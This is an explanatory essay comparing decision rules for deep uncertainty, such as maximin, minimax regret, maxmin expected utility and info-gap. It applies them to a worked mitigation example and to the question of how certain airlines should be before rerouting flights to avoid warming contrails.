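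The usual objection to averaging the results across states is that the answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example in which higher numbers are better. One option gives 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the other gives 1 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. But if someone describes the second state as two states with the same results, the averages become 4 and 5 and the second option wins, even though nothing about the world has changed.

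Real problems often have no natural division into equally likely cases. Gilboa and Marinacci imagine a woman named Mary who doesn't know whether the planet will warm by at least 4 degrees in the next ten years. If she puts the chance at 50 percent because there are two possibilities, the same argument gives 50 percent for at least 5 degrees. But warming of at least 5 degrees must be less likely, unless warming between 4 and 5 degrees is impossible. They conclude that in most real problems we know too much to weight the possibilities equally but too little to settle on one set of probabilities.

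### Using no probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald worried about where people were supposed to get their starting probabilities. In 1950 he proposed a rule that doesn't use any. Maximin compares the worst result of each option and chooses the option whose worst result is best:

choose the option with the smallest maximum loss

The company can lose at most 5 by acting and at most 100 by doing nothing, so it should act. The attraction is that the company is guaranteed to lose no more than 5.

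But maximin considers only the worst case. The company would pay 5 even if the chance of the large harm were one in a million, and it would still pay if the mitigation cost 99. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that maximin also ignores the data when doctors use a randomised trial to choose between treatments. If the doctors know how well the old treatment works, the only complete protection against a harmful new one is never to adopt it, because a harmful treatment could do well in a trial by chance.

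The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule, which also takes the best case into account:

score = w × (worst loss) + (1 − w) × (best loss)

According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz introduced his rule in a February 1951 discussion paper for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. The company chooses w, a number between 0 and 1 that represents its pessimism, and then picks the option with the lower score. In the example, acting scores 5 and doing nothing scores 1 + 99w, so the company should act if w is above about 0.04. The scores still depend only on the extremes, so changing the middle harm from 10 to 90 would have no effect. It is also hard to justify choosing one value of w over another.

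Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Regret is the difference between the loss from an option and the smallest loss the company could have had in the same state:

regret = (loss from this option) − (smallest loss available in this state)

The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret.

| | Harm is 1 | Harm is 10 | Harm is 100 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
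| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 95 | 95 |

The company should again act, because acting wastes only 4 if the harm is 1, while doing nothing misses a saving of 95 if the harm is 100. This rule is less pessimistic than maximin because regret leaves out any loss the company could not have avoided.

Savage later turned against minimax rules, and in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) he lists them among the "ill-founded" devices of the statisticians who define probability as long-run frequency. *Econometrics For Decision Making* defends minimax regret, partly because it leads to more sensible choices than maximin when there are trial data to learn from.

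### When the mitigation can backfire

So far these rules have all favoured acting, except expected utility when the large harm is very unlikely. In a possible fourth state, the side effect would do harm of only 1, but the mitigation itself would do damage of 120. Including the cost of 5, the company would lose 125 by acting.

| | Harm is 1 | Harm is 10 | Harm is 100 | Harm is 1, mitigation backfires |
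|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 |

Maximin, minimax regret and equal weighting now all favour doing nothing.

| Rule | Act | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst loss) | 125 | 100 |
| Minimax regret (maximum regret) | 124 | 95 |
| Equal weighting (average loss) | 35 | 28 |

Hurwicz's rule ranks acting now below the alternative for every value of w, because acting now is worse in both the worst case and the best case.

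The agreement between these rules should count for less than it seems to, because a modest change in the estimated damage from backfire can change what they recommend. If that damage were 90 instead of 120, all three rules in the table would favour acting. Someone using maximin or minimax regret therefore needs a good estimate of how bad the backfire could be, but would make the same choice whether its probability was 1 percent or 90 percent.

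Expected utility depends on that probability. Let q be the chance of backfire, and suppose the other three states are equally likely. The expected losses are

act: 5 + 120q

do nothing: 37 − 36q

Acting has the lower expected loss as long as q, the chance of backfire, is below 32/156, or about 20 percent. Equal weighting gives each of the four states, including backfire, a 25 percent chance, so it favours doing nothing. If engineers had good reason to think the chance of backfire was 5 percent, the expected loss would be 11 from acting and about 35 from doing nothing.

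Making the mitigation cheaper would hardly help. Maximin, minimax regret and equal weighting would reject it even if it were free, and the highest acceptable chance of backfire would rise only from about 20 to 24 percent. The company would gain more from finding a mitigation that is less likely to backfire.

### Inconsistent choices

The four-state example also shows an inconsistency in some of the rules. Suppose the company must pay an unrelated bill of 30 if the harm turns out to be 100, whether or not it acts. The bill should make no difference to the decision, because the company can't avoid it. But it raises the worst loss from doing nothing from 100 to 130, which is more than the worst loss from acting, 125, so maximin now favours acting. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls the requirement that such a change not matter "bonus invariance", and notes that maximin (Wald's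 rule) and Hurwicz's rule both violate it. Minimax regret satisfies it, because regret compares options within the same state, so the bill cancels out.

Minimax regret has a different defect. Suppose someone offers the company a bet that would leave it 40 better off overall if the harm is 100, but with a loss of 200 in every other state. It would be a terrible choice, and the rule rejects it. But its availability changes the regrets for the other options:

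| | Maximum regret without the bet | Maximum regret with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 124 | 124 |
| Do nothing | 95 | 140 |
| Take the bet | – | 199 |

If the harm is 100, the best available result is now a gain of 40 instead of a loss of 5, so the regret from doing nothing rises by 45. The company should now act, but only because a bet that it won't take is available.

Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), the problem is very widespread, and theorists have recognised it since Savage's original paper. Removing an option can cause the same problem. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three of her four possible actions. When one of those three is removed, she strictly prefers one of the remaining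 two to the other.

The statistician Herman Chernoff made this criticism of minimax regret in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* replies that it is not a good reason to abandon the rule. When a single option has the smallest maximum regret, no other option can be at least as good in every state and better in one, so the rule doesn't lead to an obviously bad choice. The rule also meets a weaker condition, used in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), that adding options can't change the choice among the old ones if an old option is still among the best in every state. The bet doesn't meet this requirement for new options because it is the best option when the harm is 100. The reply is reasonable for one person with a fixed list of options, but less reassuring when interested parties can influence the list, because they could change the decision by adding a proposal that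 nobody would adopt.

In *Games Against Nature* (1951), Milnor began the practice of judging decision rules by the consistency conditions they meet. Gustafsson proves that no rule can meet all of the most attractive conditions. The proof needs only three options.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose that states 2 and 3 are really one state split in two, and that splitting makes no difference. Then A gives 2 in state 1 and 1 in the combined state, while B gives 1 in state 1 and 2 in the combined state. With no reason to think either state more likely, A and B are equally good. B and C are also equally good, because they give the same results with states 1 and 3 swapped. So A and C are equally good, even though C is better than A in state 2 and no worse in the others.

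Any rule must therefore violate at least one of the assumptions behind this argument. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule rank A and C as equal, even though C is plainly better. Under minimax regret, adding options can change the ranking, and in some cases an option like C is not ranked higher. Equal weighting ranks C above A, but its rankings are sensitive to how people divide up the states.

Gustafsson concludes that this sensitivity is a problem for every plausible rule, so it isn't a reason to reject equal weighting in particular. This is a fair defence, but the company still doesn't know which list of states to use. If it split the harm of 100 into two states because there were two ways it could happen, equal weighting would again favour acting, with an average loss of 29 compared with about 42 for not acting.

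### When experts disagree about the probabilities

People often have some information about probabilities, but not enough to assign a single probability to each outcome. Gilboa and Marinacci entered the details of a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol into five online calculators of heart disease risk, and the results ranged from 25 to 53 percent. This range gives the patient some information, but to get a single probability the patient would have to choose one calculator or a way to average the results.

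Gilboa and Schmeidler developed a rule for such cases in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. It works out each option's expected utility under every set of probabilities that the decision maker takes seriously, and judges the option by the lowest result:

value of an option = the lowest expected utility under any set of probabilities considered

Suppose the company's experts agree that the first three states are equally likely, but their estimates of the chance of backfire range from 5 to 30 percent.

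| | Expected loss if backfire has a 5% chance | Expected loss if backfire has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 11 | 41 |
| Do nothing | 35.2 | 26.2 |

The worst expected loss is 41 from acting and 35.2 from doing nothing, so the company should do nothing. If the highest estimated probability of backfire were 20 percent, the worst expected loss from acting would be 29, and the company should act. Unlike ordinary maximin, this rule responds to evidence that narrows the range of probabilities.

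The company has judged acting by the expert most pessimistic about backfire, and doing nothing by the expert most optimistic about it. Gilboa and Marinacci say this approach can seem "almost paranoid". They add that the set of probabilities need not include everything the evidence allows. A company less worried by uncertainty could use a narrower set.

That flexibility is also a problem, because the set then mixes what people believe with how cautious they are. A company that uses a wider range than another may have less information or may dislike uncertainty more. Applying Hurwicz's idea to the lowest and highest expected utilities makes the rule less extreme, but someone still has to choose the weight.

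The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every set of probabilities they consider. Otherwise the options have no ranking, and one way to decide is to keep the existing policy. The company's experts disagree about which option is better, so by that rule it would not start mitigation, but would not stop if it had already started. Gilboa and Marinacci think this may reasonably describe how organisations behave, although many people consider it less than rational.

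Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate beliefs from caution. Their rule has three steps. The decision maker first works out an option's expected utility under each expert's probabilities. They then put each result through a function φ, which gives extra weight to bad results if they dislike not knowing the odds. Finally they average the answers, using weights m₁, m₂ and so on for how likely each expert is to be right:

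value = m₁ × φ(E₁) + m₂ × φ(E₂) + …

Here E₁ is the option's expected utility according to the first expert. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected utility with the experts' probabilities averaged. If φ bends downwards, the decision maker prefers options whose expected utility varies less from one expert to another. A convenient version is

φ(x) = −(1/k) × e^(−kx)

where a higher k means a stronger dislike of unknown odds.

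Suppose the company thinks the 5 percent and 30 percent estimates of backfire are equally likely to be right. Simple averaging gives an expected loss of 26 from acting and about 31 from doing nothing, so the company should act. When k, the degree of ambiguity aversion, is 0.01, acting is as bad as a certain loss of 27.1 and doing nothing is as bad as one of 30.8, so the company should still act. When k is 0.1, these figures are 34.6 and 31.7, so the company should do nothing. As k grows, they approach 41 and 35.2, the worst-case expected losses that the company would compare under maxmin expected utility. Klibanoff and colleagues describe that rule as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

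In this example, a stronger dislike of unknown odds makes the company less willing to take precautions, because its experts disagree mainly about whether the mitigation is safe. If they disagreed only about the size of the original harm, the same dislike would make the company more willing to take them.

The smooth rule is hard to apply because the company must decide how likely each expert is to be right. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that this requires probabilities over a much larger set of possibilities. Klibanoff and colleagues derived the rule partly from preferences about bets on which set of probabilities is correct, but such bets rarely exist. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived it from preferences about ordinary options. This gives the rule a firmer theoretical basis, but the company must still weight the experts even if it has no idea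 which one to trust.

### Requiring a high chance of benefit

A probability-of-benefit rule asks how likely the mitigation is to do more good than harm:

act only if the probability that acting beats doing nothing is at least t

In the original example with three states, acting is better when the harm is 10 or 100. If the threshold t is, say, 95 percent, the company should act only if the chance that the harm is 1 is no more than 5 percent. If the three states are equally likely, the chance that acting is better is 67 percent, so under this rule the company should do nothing, even though its expected loss would be 37 if it does nothing and 5 if it acts.

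The rule depends on how often the mitigation helps, not how much, so replacing the harm of 100 with a harm of a million would not change the result. The rule can also allow dangerous measures. A mitigation with a 96 percent chance of saving 1 and a 4 percent chance of doing damage of 1,000 would pass, even though its average effect would be a net loss of about 39.

Borella and colleagues, who tested this kind of rule for contrails, describe a flight from London to Newark in December 2024. In their main forecast, rerouting it would have a climate benefit equivalent to 151 tonnes of CO2. Across their full range of weather forecasts and model settings, the average benefit was about 25 tonnes, and 40.3 percent of the results showed net harm. An airline that accepts no more than a 5 percent risk of harm would leave the flight on its usual route. But if it rerouted 100 flights like this one, it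 could expect to prevent warming equivalent to about 2,500 tonnes of CO2.

There are still reasons to want a high chance of benefit. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it, and a new programme may lose public support if its early actions backfire. A company with these concerns could give double weight to damage from the mitigation, or add a penalty for lost trust, and then compare expected losses. This would make it more cautious while still taking the size of the benefit into account.

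### Settling for a good enough result

People who doubt they can find the best option may use robust satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough in a wide range of circumstances. Analysts at RAND developed a version called robust decision making, in which a computer tests each plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Analysts using it look for the conditions in which a plan fails to meet a chosen standard, and then try to improve the plan.

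Suppose the company can tolerate a loss of 20. In the example without backfire, acting keeps the loss within that limit in all three states, while doing nothing exceeds it when the harm is 100. If the mitigation can backfire, each option exceeds the limit in one state. The analysts would then look for a third option, such as a small trial that could reveal whether the mitigation backfires. This search for better options is the method's main advantage over rules that only rank an existing list.

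The result still depends on the standard. If the company could tolerate a loss of 110, doing nothing would meet it in all four states and acting would fail in one. The result also depends on which futures the analyst includes. Choosing the plan that succeeds in the most futures in effect gives each future equal weight, so adding more futures of one kind could change the answer.

Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before an option becomes unacceptable:

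robustness = the largest error in the estimate at which the loss is still acceptable

The rule is to choose the most robust option. Suppose the company can accept a loss of up to 50, and its best estimates are that the harm is 10 and the mitigation does no damage. Doing nothing is acceptable unless the harm estimate is too low by more than 40. Acting is acceptable unless the damage estimate is too low by more than 45, so acting is more robust. If the best estimate of harm were 1 instead, doing nothing could withstand an error of 49, so the company should do nothing.

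The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the method's best-known critic, argues in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* that its test of robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin, equivalent to an older measure called the radius of stability. This local measure examines only the area around the estimate. In *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, he says that this suits small errors, but that info-gap's supporters recommend the method when the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities is vast.

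The example supports his criticism. The company's choice depended on whether its best estimate was 1 or 10, and neither calculation included the possibility that the harm was 100 or the damage 120. The same kind of test is useful when the estimate is fairly good, but under deep uncertainty nobody has a good enough estimate to start from.

### The most each rule would pay

If a mitigation removes all the harm and can't backfire, most of these rules set a maximum price for it. The table shows the maximum prices when the harm is 1, 10 or 100.

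| Rule | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 100 |
| Minimax regret | 50.5 |
| Hurwicz's rule, with equal weight on the best and worst cases | 50.5 |
| Equal weighting | 37 |
| Expected utility, with a 5% chance of 100 and otherwise 1 | 5.95 |
| 95% probability of benefit, with the three harms equally likely | 1 |

The rules that allow for disagreement between experts fit the same pattern. Under maxmin expected utility, the company should pay any price up to the highest expert estimate of the expected harm. Bewley's rule recommends a new mitigation only if it costs less than the lowest estimate. The smooth rule's limit is between the average estimate and the highest, and it rises the more the company dislikes unknown odds.

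People who prefer different rules will therefore disagree about a mitigation that costs 40. They will mostly agree about one that costs 5, which is justified under every rule in the table except the probability-of-benefit rule. Someone who uses expected utility might also reject it, but only if they are confident that large harms are very unlikely. A mitigation that costs less than 1 is justified under every rule in the table, because the smallest possible harm is larger than its cost.

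## How sure should an airline be before it reroutes a flight?

An airline that looked only at expected benefit would reroute a flight whenever the average gain was worth the extra fuel, even if the detour had a large chance of doing harm. Some climate scientists want more assurance, and have proposed ways to estimate the probability that avoiding contrails helps the climate. One method applies to aviation as a whole, and others apply to single flights, where certainty is harder to get and an airline that insists on it gives up more of the benefit.

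### A risk curve for all of aviation

Prather, Gettelman and Penner proposed the method for aviation as a whole in *Trade-offs in aviation impacts on climate favour non-CO2 mitigation* (2025). It uses global warming per activity, which adds up the forcing that a year of some activity causes over a fixed period. Global warming potential is calculated per kilogram of gas emitted, so it doesn't suit contrails, which aren't emitted by the kilogram. The new metric doesn't divide by mass, so people can use it to compare contrails, CO2 and nitrogen oxides directly.

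For aviation in 2018, over 100 years, their central values are 33 for contrails and 81 for CO2, in the same units. If airlines burned 1 percent more fuel, the CO2 effect would rise by 0.81. Each 1 percent cut in contrail forcing would offset 0.33 of that, so airlines would have to cut contrail forcing by about 2.5 percent to break even.

Both values are uncertain, so Prather and colleagues gave each a log-normal distribution, a skewed bell curve that never falls below zero. They could then calculate

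chance of benefit = probability that (contrail effect / CO2 effect) is at least 1/N

where N is the percentage cut in contrail forcing for each 1 percent of extra CO2. Gierens reproduced the resulting risk curve from the values in their paper.

| Cut in contrail forcing for each 1% of extra CO2 | Chance that the climate benefits |
|---|---|
| 1% | less than 10% |
| 2.5% | about 50% |
| 3% | about 67% |
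| 5% | about 90% |

The university's press release, *Smarter flight decisions can cool the planet, UC Irvine study shows* (Vasich, 2025), reports that a 3 to 5 percent cut in contrails can outweigh a 1 percent increase in CO2, but it leaves out the probabilities. With a 3 percent cut, there is still a one in three chance that the trade increases warming.

Contrail avoidance should do far better than either figure. The German Aerospace Center's summary, *Climate protection solutions in aviation*, describes the paper's example of 85,000 flight paths, on which airlines could cut the climate impact of contrails by 73 percent for less than 1 percent more CO2. Prather and colleagues put the chance of a net benefit above 99 percent. The figures match the American Airlines simulation described earlier, in which the fleet burned 0.11 percent more fuel. The percentage cut in contrail impact is then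 more than 600 times the percentage increase in CO2, which is over 100 times the ratio the curve requires for a 90 percent chance of success.

Voigt (2025), in *Solving aviation's climate-action conundrum*, a commentary published alongside the paper, called the method a tool that "cuts through the uncertainties". But Gierens, who works at the same German institute, concluded that it was inadequate for its purpose.

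### What Gierens objects to

Gierens complains that the percentages are unclear, because the paper describes them in some places as changes in emissions and in others as changes in forcing. He works out that they have to be percentages of the total forcing from all aviation. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that a single flight is worth rerouting if it burns 1 percent more fuel and leaves 5 percent less contrail. If the contrail would have cooled the planet, for example, the detour would add warming both by burning more fuel and by reducing that cooling.

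Gierens also argues that the method puts uncertain numbers on both sides of the comparison. Suppose an operator knows that a measure will reduce contrail forcing by ten times as much as it increases CO2 forcing. To find this measure on the risk curve, the operator has to convert both changes to percentages by dividing each by a total that nobody knows exactly. When he simulated this, the true position was riskier than 1 to 10 in nearly two thirds of cases. To be 99 percent sure of a ratio of 1 to 5 or better, the operator would need a reduction in contrail forcing about 22 times the increase in CO2 forcing.

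This is correct for someone who knows the absolute changes in forcing, but airlines usually know only percentage changes. A trial can show that contrail length fell by about half, and a simulation can show that fuel use rose by 0.1 percent, but nobody can measure the change in forcing in watts. An airline that starts with percentages doesn't need to convert anything, and the risk curve works as intended if contrail length and forcing fall by similar percentages.

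Gierens goes further and writes that "a mitigation measure with uncertain outcome should not be taken." Taken literally, this would rule out contrail avoidance, along with most other responses to deep uncertainty. It is also hard to reconcile with his own recommendation that airlines use sets of weather forecasts to plan individual flights, since the outcome of those detours is uncertain too.

His objection to the log-normal distribution is stronger. Researchers have too few independent estimates to know the shape of the uncertainty, so the choice of distribution is partly arbitrary. He demonstrates the problem with a version of the risk calculation based on surface temperature. In one climate model, a unit of contrail forcing warms the surface 0.38 times as much as a unit of CO2 forcing, so a measure must remove more than 2.63 units of contrail forcing for each unit of CO2 forcing it adds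 to reduce warming on average. A measure that removes three units exceeds this threshold, but with log-normal distributions Gierens finds only a 40 percent chance that it helps, because most of a log-normal distribution lies below its average. Normal distributions with the same averages and spreads would give about 56 percent, so the choice of distribution determines whether the measure is more likely to help or to harm.

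The choice matters less for Prather and colleagues' conclusions. With the normal distributions that Gierens fitted to their values, the chance of benefit is about 72 percent for a 3 percent cut and 91 percent for a 5 percent cut, close to the original figures. The main difference is at the far end of the curve, where a normal distribution leaves nearly a 1 percent chance that contrails cool the planet on average. The chance of benefit therefore can't rise much above 99 percent, however little fuel the detours burn. The satellite evidence of net warming over the Americas makes average cooling less plausible, so ruling it out in advance probably introduces little error.

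Gierens also counted the nitrogen oxides from the extra fuel. They create ozone, a greenhouse gas, and including that effect alone raises the break-even cut from about 2.5 percent to roughly 4 percent. But nitrogen oxides also remove methane, and when he included both effects, they nearly cancelled, so the curve changed little.

None of these corrections comes close to overturning the case for a fleet-wide programme that works even moderately well. A programme that achieved a tenth of the simulated ratio would still be far above the range where the outcome is in doubt. Smith and colleagues similarly estimate that the extra CO2 would cause about a hundredth of the warming that avoiding contrails would prevent.

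However, the curve is based on global annual averages, while a single contrail's effect depends on the hour, the weather and the clouds below. Gierens is right that this makes the method unusable for single flights, so airlines need another way to choose which flights to reroute.

### Requiring a 95 percent chance for each flight

Johansson and colleagues tried two rules on their 477,923 North Atlantic flights. For each flight, they compared the social cost of its contrails with the social cost of its CO2. The social cost of an emission is the present value of all the damage it causes. They assumed that a detour adds 1 percent to a flight's fuel use and prevents all of its contrails, so a detour helps if the contrails do more than 1 percent as much damage as the CO2.

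In the main estimate, 34 percent of the flights pass this test, or about nine in ten of those that leave warming contrails. The stricter rule requires at least a 95 percent chance of benefit, based on 1,000 estimates for each flight. These estimates combine ten versions of the weather with 100 random values for the strength of contrail warming.

| Extra fuel for a detour | Flights worth rerouting on the main estimate | Flights with at least a 95% chance of benefit |
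|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33–35% | 21–24% |
| 5% | 28–33% | 16–22% |

The ranges reflect different discount rates, which make little difference. Multiplying the fuel penalty by five also makes less difference than requiring 95 percent certainty. So for many flights, the main doubt is not whether the contrail does enough damage to justify the extra fuel.

The table also shows roughly where the doubt comes from. The low end of the range for contrail strength is about a third of the main estimate, so uncertainty about strength alone could disqualify a flight only if its contrails do between 1 and about 3 percent as much damage as its CO2. Raising the bar from 1 to 5 percent removes only 2 to 5 percent of all flights, so at most 5 percent fall in that band. The stricter rule removes more than twice as many. Most of the other flights it removes must fail because the ten versions of the weather differ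 on whether the flight leaves a warming contrail at all.

These results probably understate what an airline gives up by requiring certainty before it reroutes a flight. Johansson and colleagues used reconstructions of past weather, which include observations made after take-off, whereas a dispatcher has only a forecast. They also assumed that every detour works. They advise caution about the results for individual flights because scientists know little about the warming from a single contrail.

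### Three ways to plan a route

Borella and colleagues used forecasts issued before departure. They simulated 1,747 flights between four airports in western Europe and three serving New York and Chicago, on 12 days spread across 2024. They tested each detour against all 3,550 combinations of their 50 weather forecasts and 71 CoCiP settings, and defined its risk as the share of combinations in which it did net damage to the climate.

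They compared three strategies.

1. A "risk-unaware" planner picks one forecast and the standard model settings, finds the route with the lowest combined cost of fuel, time and climate damage, and flies it if it has a predicted climate benefit.
2. A "risk-informed" planner finds the same route, then tests it against the other forecasts and settings. If the risk is above a chosen limit, the aircraft flies its usual route.
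3. A "risk-optimised" planner finds the best route for each of the 50 forecasts and tests every one of those routes against all the forecasts. The planner discards the routes that exceed the risk limit and picks the one with the highest average benefit from the rest.

Borella and colleagues use the term "no-regret policy" for the strictest version of the last two strategies, in which the risk limit is zero. Economists use the term differently, for a measure that would be worth taking even if the feared harm turned out to be nothing.

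The New York to London flight described earlier is the paper's flight A, and the London to Newark flight is flight B. The climate benefits below are in tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

| | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fuel for the detour | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Benefit predicted from one forecast | 125 | 151 |
| Range across the 71 model settings | 88 to 163 | 119 to 217 |
| Worst result across the 50 forecasts | about 50 | about −210 |
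| Average across all combinations | about 125 | about 25 |
| Estimated risk of net damage | 0% | 40.3% |

Based on a single forecast, B is the better flight to reroute because it has a larger benefit and a smaller fuel penalty. A risk-unaware planner would reroute both flights, while a risk-informed planner with a limit of 5 percent would reroute only A.

B's risk comes from the forecast rather than the model settings. The settings change how strongly the contrails warm the planet, and with the original forecast the detour helps under all of them. When Borella and colleagues kept the standard settings and changed the forecast, the detour did net damage in 21 cases out of 50.

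The extra fuel doesn't explain the damage either, because the detour burns only about 0.1 tonnes more, which produces about a third of a tonne of CO2. Almost all of the 210 tonnes of damage must come from contrails, most likely new ones that form because the humid air is not where the planner expected. On flight A, the aircraft could descend below the humid region. On flight B, the region covered several flight levels and lay across the aircraft's path, so the detour went around it to the north. If the region were actually further north, the detour could take the aircraft straight into it.

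Better knowledge of how strongly contrails warm the planet would therefore do little to reduce the risk that rerouting flight B does harm. If contrails warmed twice as much as CoCiP predicts, both the benefit in the 29 forecasts where the detour helps and the damage in the 21 where it harms would double. The risk would still be about 40 percent. To reduce it, the airline needs a better humidity forecast or a different route.

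The prediction of 151 tonnes for B was also partly due to chance. The researchers planned the route using the first of 50 equally likely forecasts, and a route designed around one forecast tends to look better in that forecast than in the others. Across all the flights, the risk-unaware strategy reduced the total climate impact by 17 percent under the forecast used for planning, but by 14 percent on average across all the forecasts and settings.

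Flight B is unusual, though. Of the 137 flights with a predicted benefit above 100 tonnes, 71 had an estimated risk of zero and only nine had a risk above 30 percent. The average risk was 5 percent. The riskiest detours mostly have small predicted benefits, because flights with large predicted benefits usually cross large humid regions, and the long detours around those regions leave a margin for forecast errors.

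### What caution costs

An airline that sets a low limit on risk reroutes fewer flights and gives up some of the benefit.

| Highest estimated risk allowed | Flights rerouted | Average predicted benefit (tonnes of CO2-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 672 | about 40,000 |
| 5% | 303 | about 35,000 |
| 0% | 164 | about 25,000 |

With a limit of 5 percent, the airline reroutes 55 percent fewer flights than with no limit but loses only 13 percent of the benefit. With a limit of zero, it reroutes 76 percent fewer flights and loses 38 percent. The flights dropped by going from no limit to 5 percent would have prevented an average of about 14 tonnes each, while those dropped by going from 5 percent to zero would have prevented about 70 tonnes each.

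Even the first group of flights may be worth rerouting, because the detours are an inexpensive way to reduce warming. The average detour in the study burned an extra 150 kilograms of fuel, which cost about $77 at the assumed fuel price, and the riskier detours tended to need less extra fuel. At 14 tonnes of CO2-equivalent avoided per flight, that comes to about $5 or less per tonne, not counting the cost of any change in flight time.

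Some of the detours in the group do harm on average, and the airline should refuse those under almost any rule. To find them, it needs to compare many forecasts, but it doesn't need a limit on risk. It could reroute a flight whenever the average benefit across all the forecasts is worth more than the fuel. This rule would accept the detour for flight B, with its average of 25 tonnes, and reject a detour that looked good in one forecast but poor in most of the others.

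Requiring a minimum benefit should also rule out many risky detours without anyone having to calculate a risk, since small benefits and high risks tend to go together. The American Airlines trial, for example, used a threshold of 10 tonnes. Sankar and colleagues chose it by looking at simulated plans for 95 earlier flights and picking a value that filtered out those for which the software found little to gain. The threshold would not have ruled out flight B, whose forecast contrail impact was 165 tonnes.

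### Planning with uncertainty from the start

The risk-informed planner can only accept or reject a single detour, while the risk-optimised planner can search for a better one. For flight B, the 50 forecasts produced three main groups of detours, which passed north of the humid region, south of it or below it. The routes with the highest average benefit were also the only ones with less than a 5 percent risk of harm, so an airline using the risk-optimised planner could reroute flight B after all.

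Borella and colleagues then applied both strategies to all 1,747 flights, with a risk limit of zero.

| Strategy | Flights rerouted | Average predicted benefit (tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | Extra fuel (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-informed | 238 | 31,144 | 56 |
| Risk-optimised | 1,058 | 62,153 | 91 |

The risk-optimised strategy yields 52 percent more benefit than the risk-unaware one, so in this simulation the airline gets both more certainty and more benefit. The two seemed to conflict largely because only one detour was considered for each flight.

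The gain is likely to be smaller in practice, for several reasons. To save computing time, the researchers included only uncertainty about the weather in this comparison and left out the 71 model settings. They say including the settings wouldn't change the general conclusion. That is plausible because the weather accounts for most of the risk, but the 52 percent figure could change. They also used the same 50 forecasts to choose the routes and to score them. Finally, 62,153 tonnes is more than the 54,755 tonnes of contrail warming predicted on the usual routes in the first forecast, so the result must depend partly on other forecasts in which the usual routes do more harm, or on detours that leave cooling contrails.

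The strategy also takes a lot of computing, and Borella and colleagues say that airlines would have to change their planning systems substantially to use it daily. The logic of comparing several detours is sound, but two of the researchers founded a climate consultancy and may have a commercial interest in more sophisticated planning, so other teams should repeat the work.

A risk of zero means that none of the simulated cases showed net damage, but the simulations contain only 50 versions of the weather, so a detour could still do harm. If the chance of harm were 6 percent, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of 50 independent forecasts would show it. Borella and colleagues changed the wording of their paper after an anonymous referee remarked that rejecting all risk in aviation would mean staying on the ground.

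A second referee objected, more seriously, that nobody has shown that the risk estimates are well calibrated. If they were, detours with an estimated risk of 10 percent would do harm about 10 percent of the time. Checking this would require measurements of the warming from individual contrails, and almost no such measurements exist. *Impact of Forecast Stability on Navigational Contrail Avoidance* found that contrail forecasts change little enough during the last two days before a flight for planners to use them, but a stable forecast can still be wrong. So if an airline promises to keep the risk on each flight below 5 percent, nobody can yet check whether it does.

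### Each flight or the whole fleet?

The best argument for judging the fleet as a whole is that the climate responds to the total. If one detour adds warming equivalent to 100 tonnes of CO2 and another prevents 150, together they prevent 50, and roughly the same people gain and lose. A medicine that cures most patients and kills a few is different, because curing one person doesn't compensate another who dies.

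An airline can also be fairly sure that its detours help overall even if it is unsure about each one. Suppose, as a simplification, that the benefit of a detour like flight B's is normally distributed with an average of 25 tonnes and a standard deviation of 100 tonnes. A single detour then has a 40 percent chance of doing harm, as in the simulations. For n detours with independent weather, the average total benefit grows in proportion to n, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of n.

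| Independent detours | Average total benefit (tonnes) | Chance that the total is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 40% |
| 10 | 250 | 21% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.6% |

An airline that rejected each of these detours as too risky would give up 2,500 tonnes of benefit to avoid a total risk of less than 1 percent.

This calculation depends on the flights being independent. Aircraft that cross the Atlantic on the same night fly through the same weather, and their planners probably use the same forecast. If the forecast puts a humid region in the wrong place, many detours can fail together. In the extreme case, ten flights that share the same error count as one, so 100 flights spread over ten nights would have a 21 percent chance of doing harm overall. The airline would need to spread them over 100 nights to reduce that risk to 0.6 percent, which an airline that flies the Atlantic every day could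 still do within a few months.

Averaging over more flights doesn't reduce errors that repeat every night. Johansson and colleagues found that differences between their ten versions of the weather almost disappeared when they added up a year of flights, but they still had to allow for CoCiP being wrong everywhere about the strength of contrail warming. Forecasts that consistently put humid air too high or too low would cause a similar problem. Before the American trial, the climate scientists Shine and Lee warned that premature rerouting could increase aviation's climate impact, and that there was no robust way to verify that rerouting worked.

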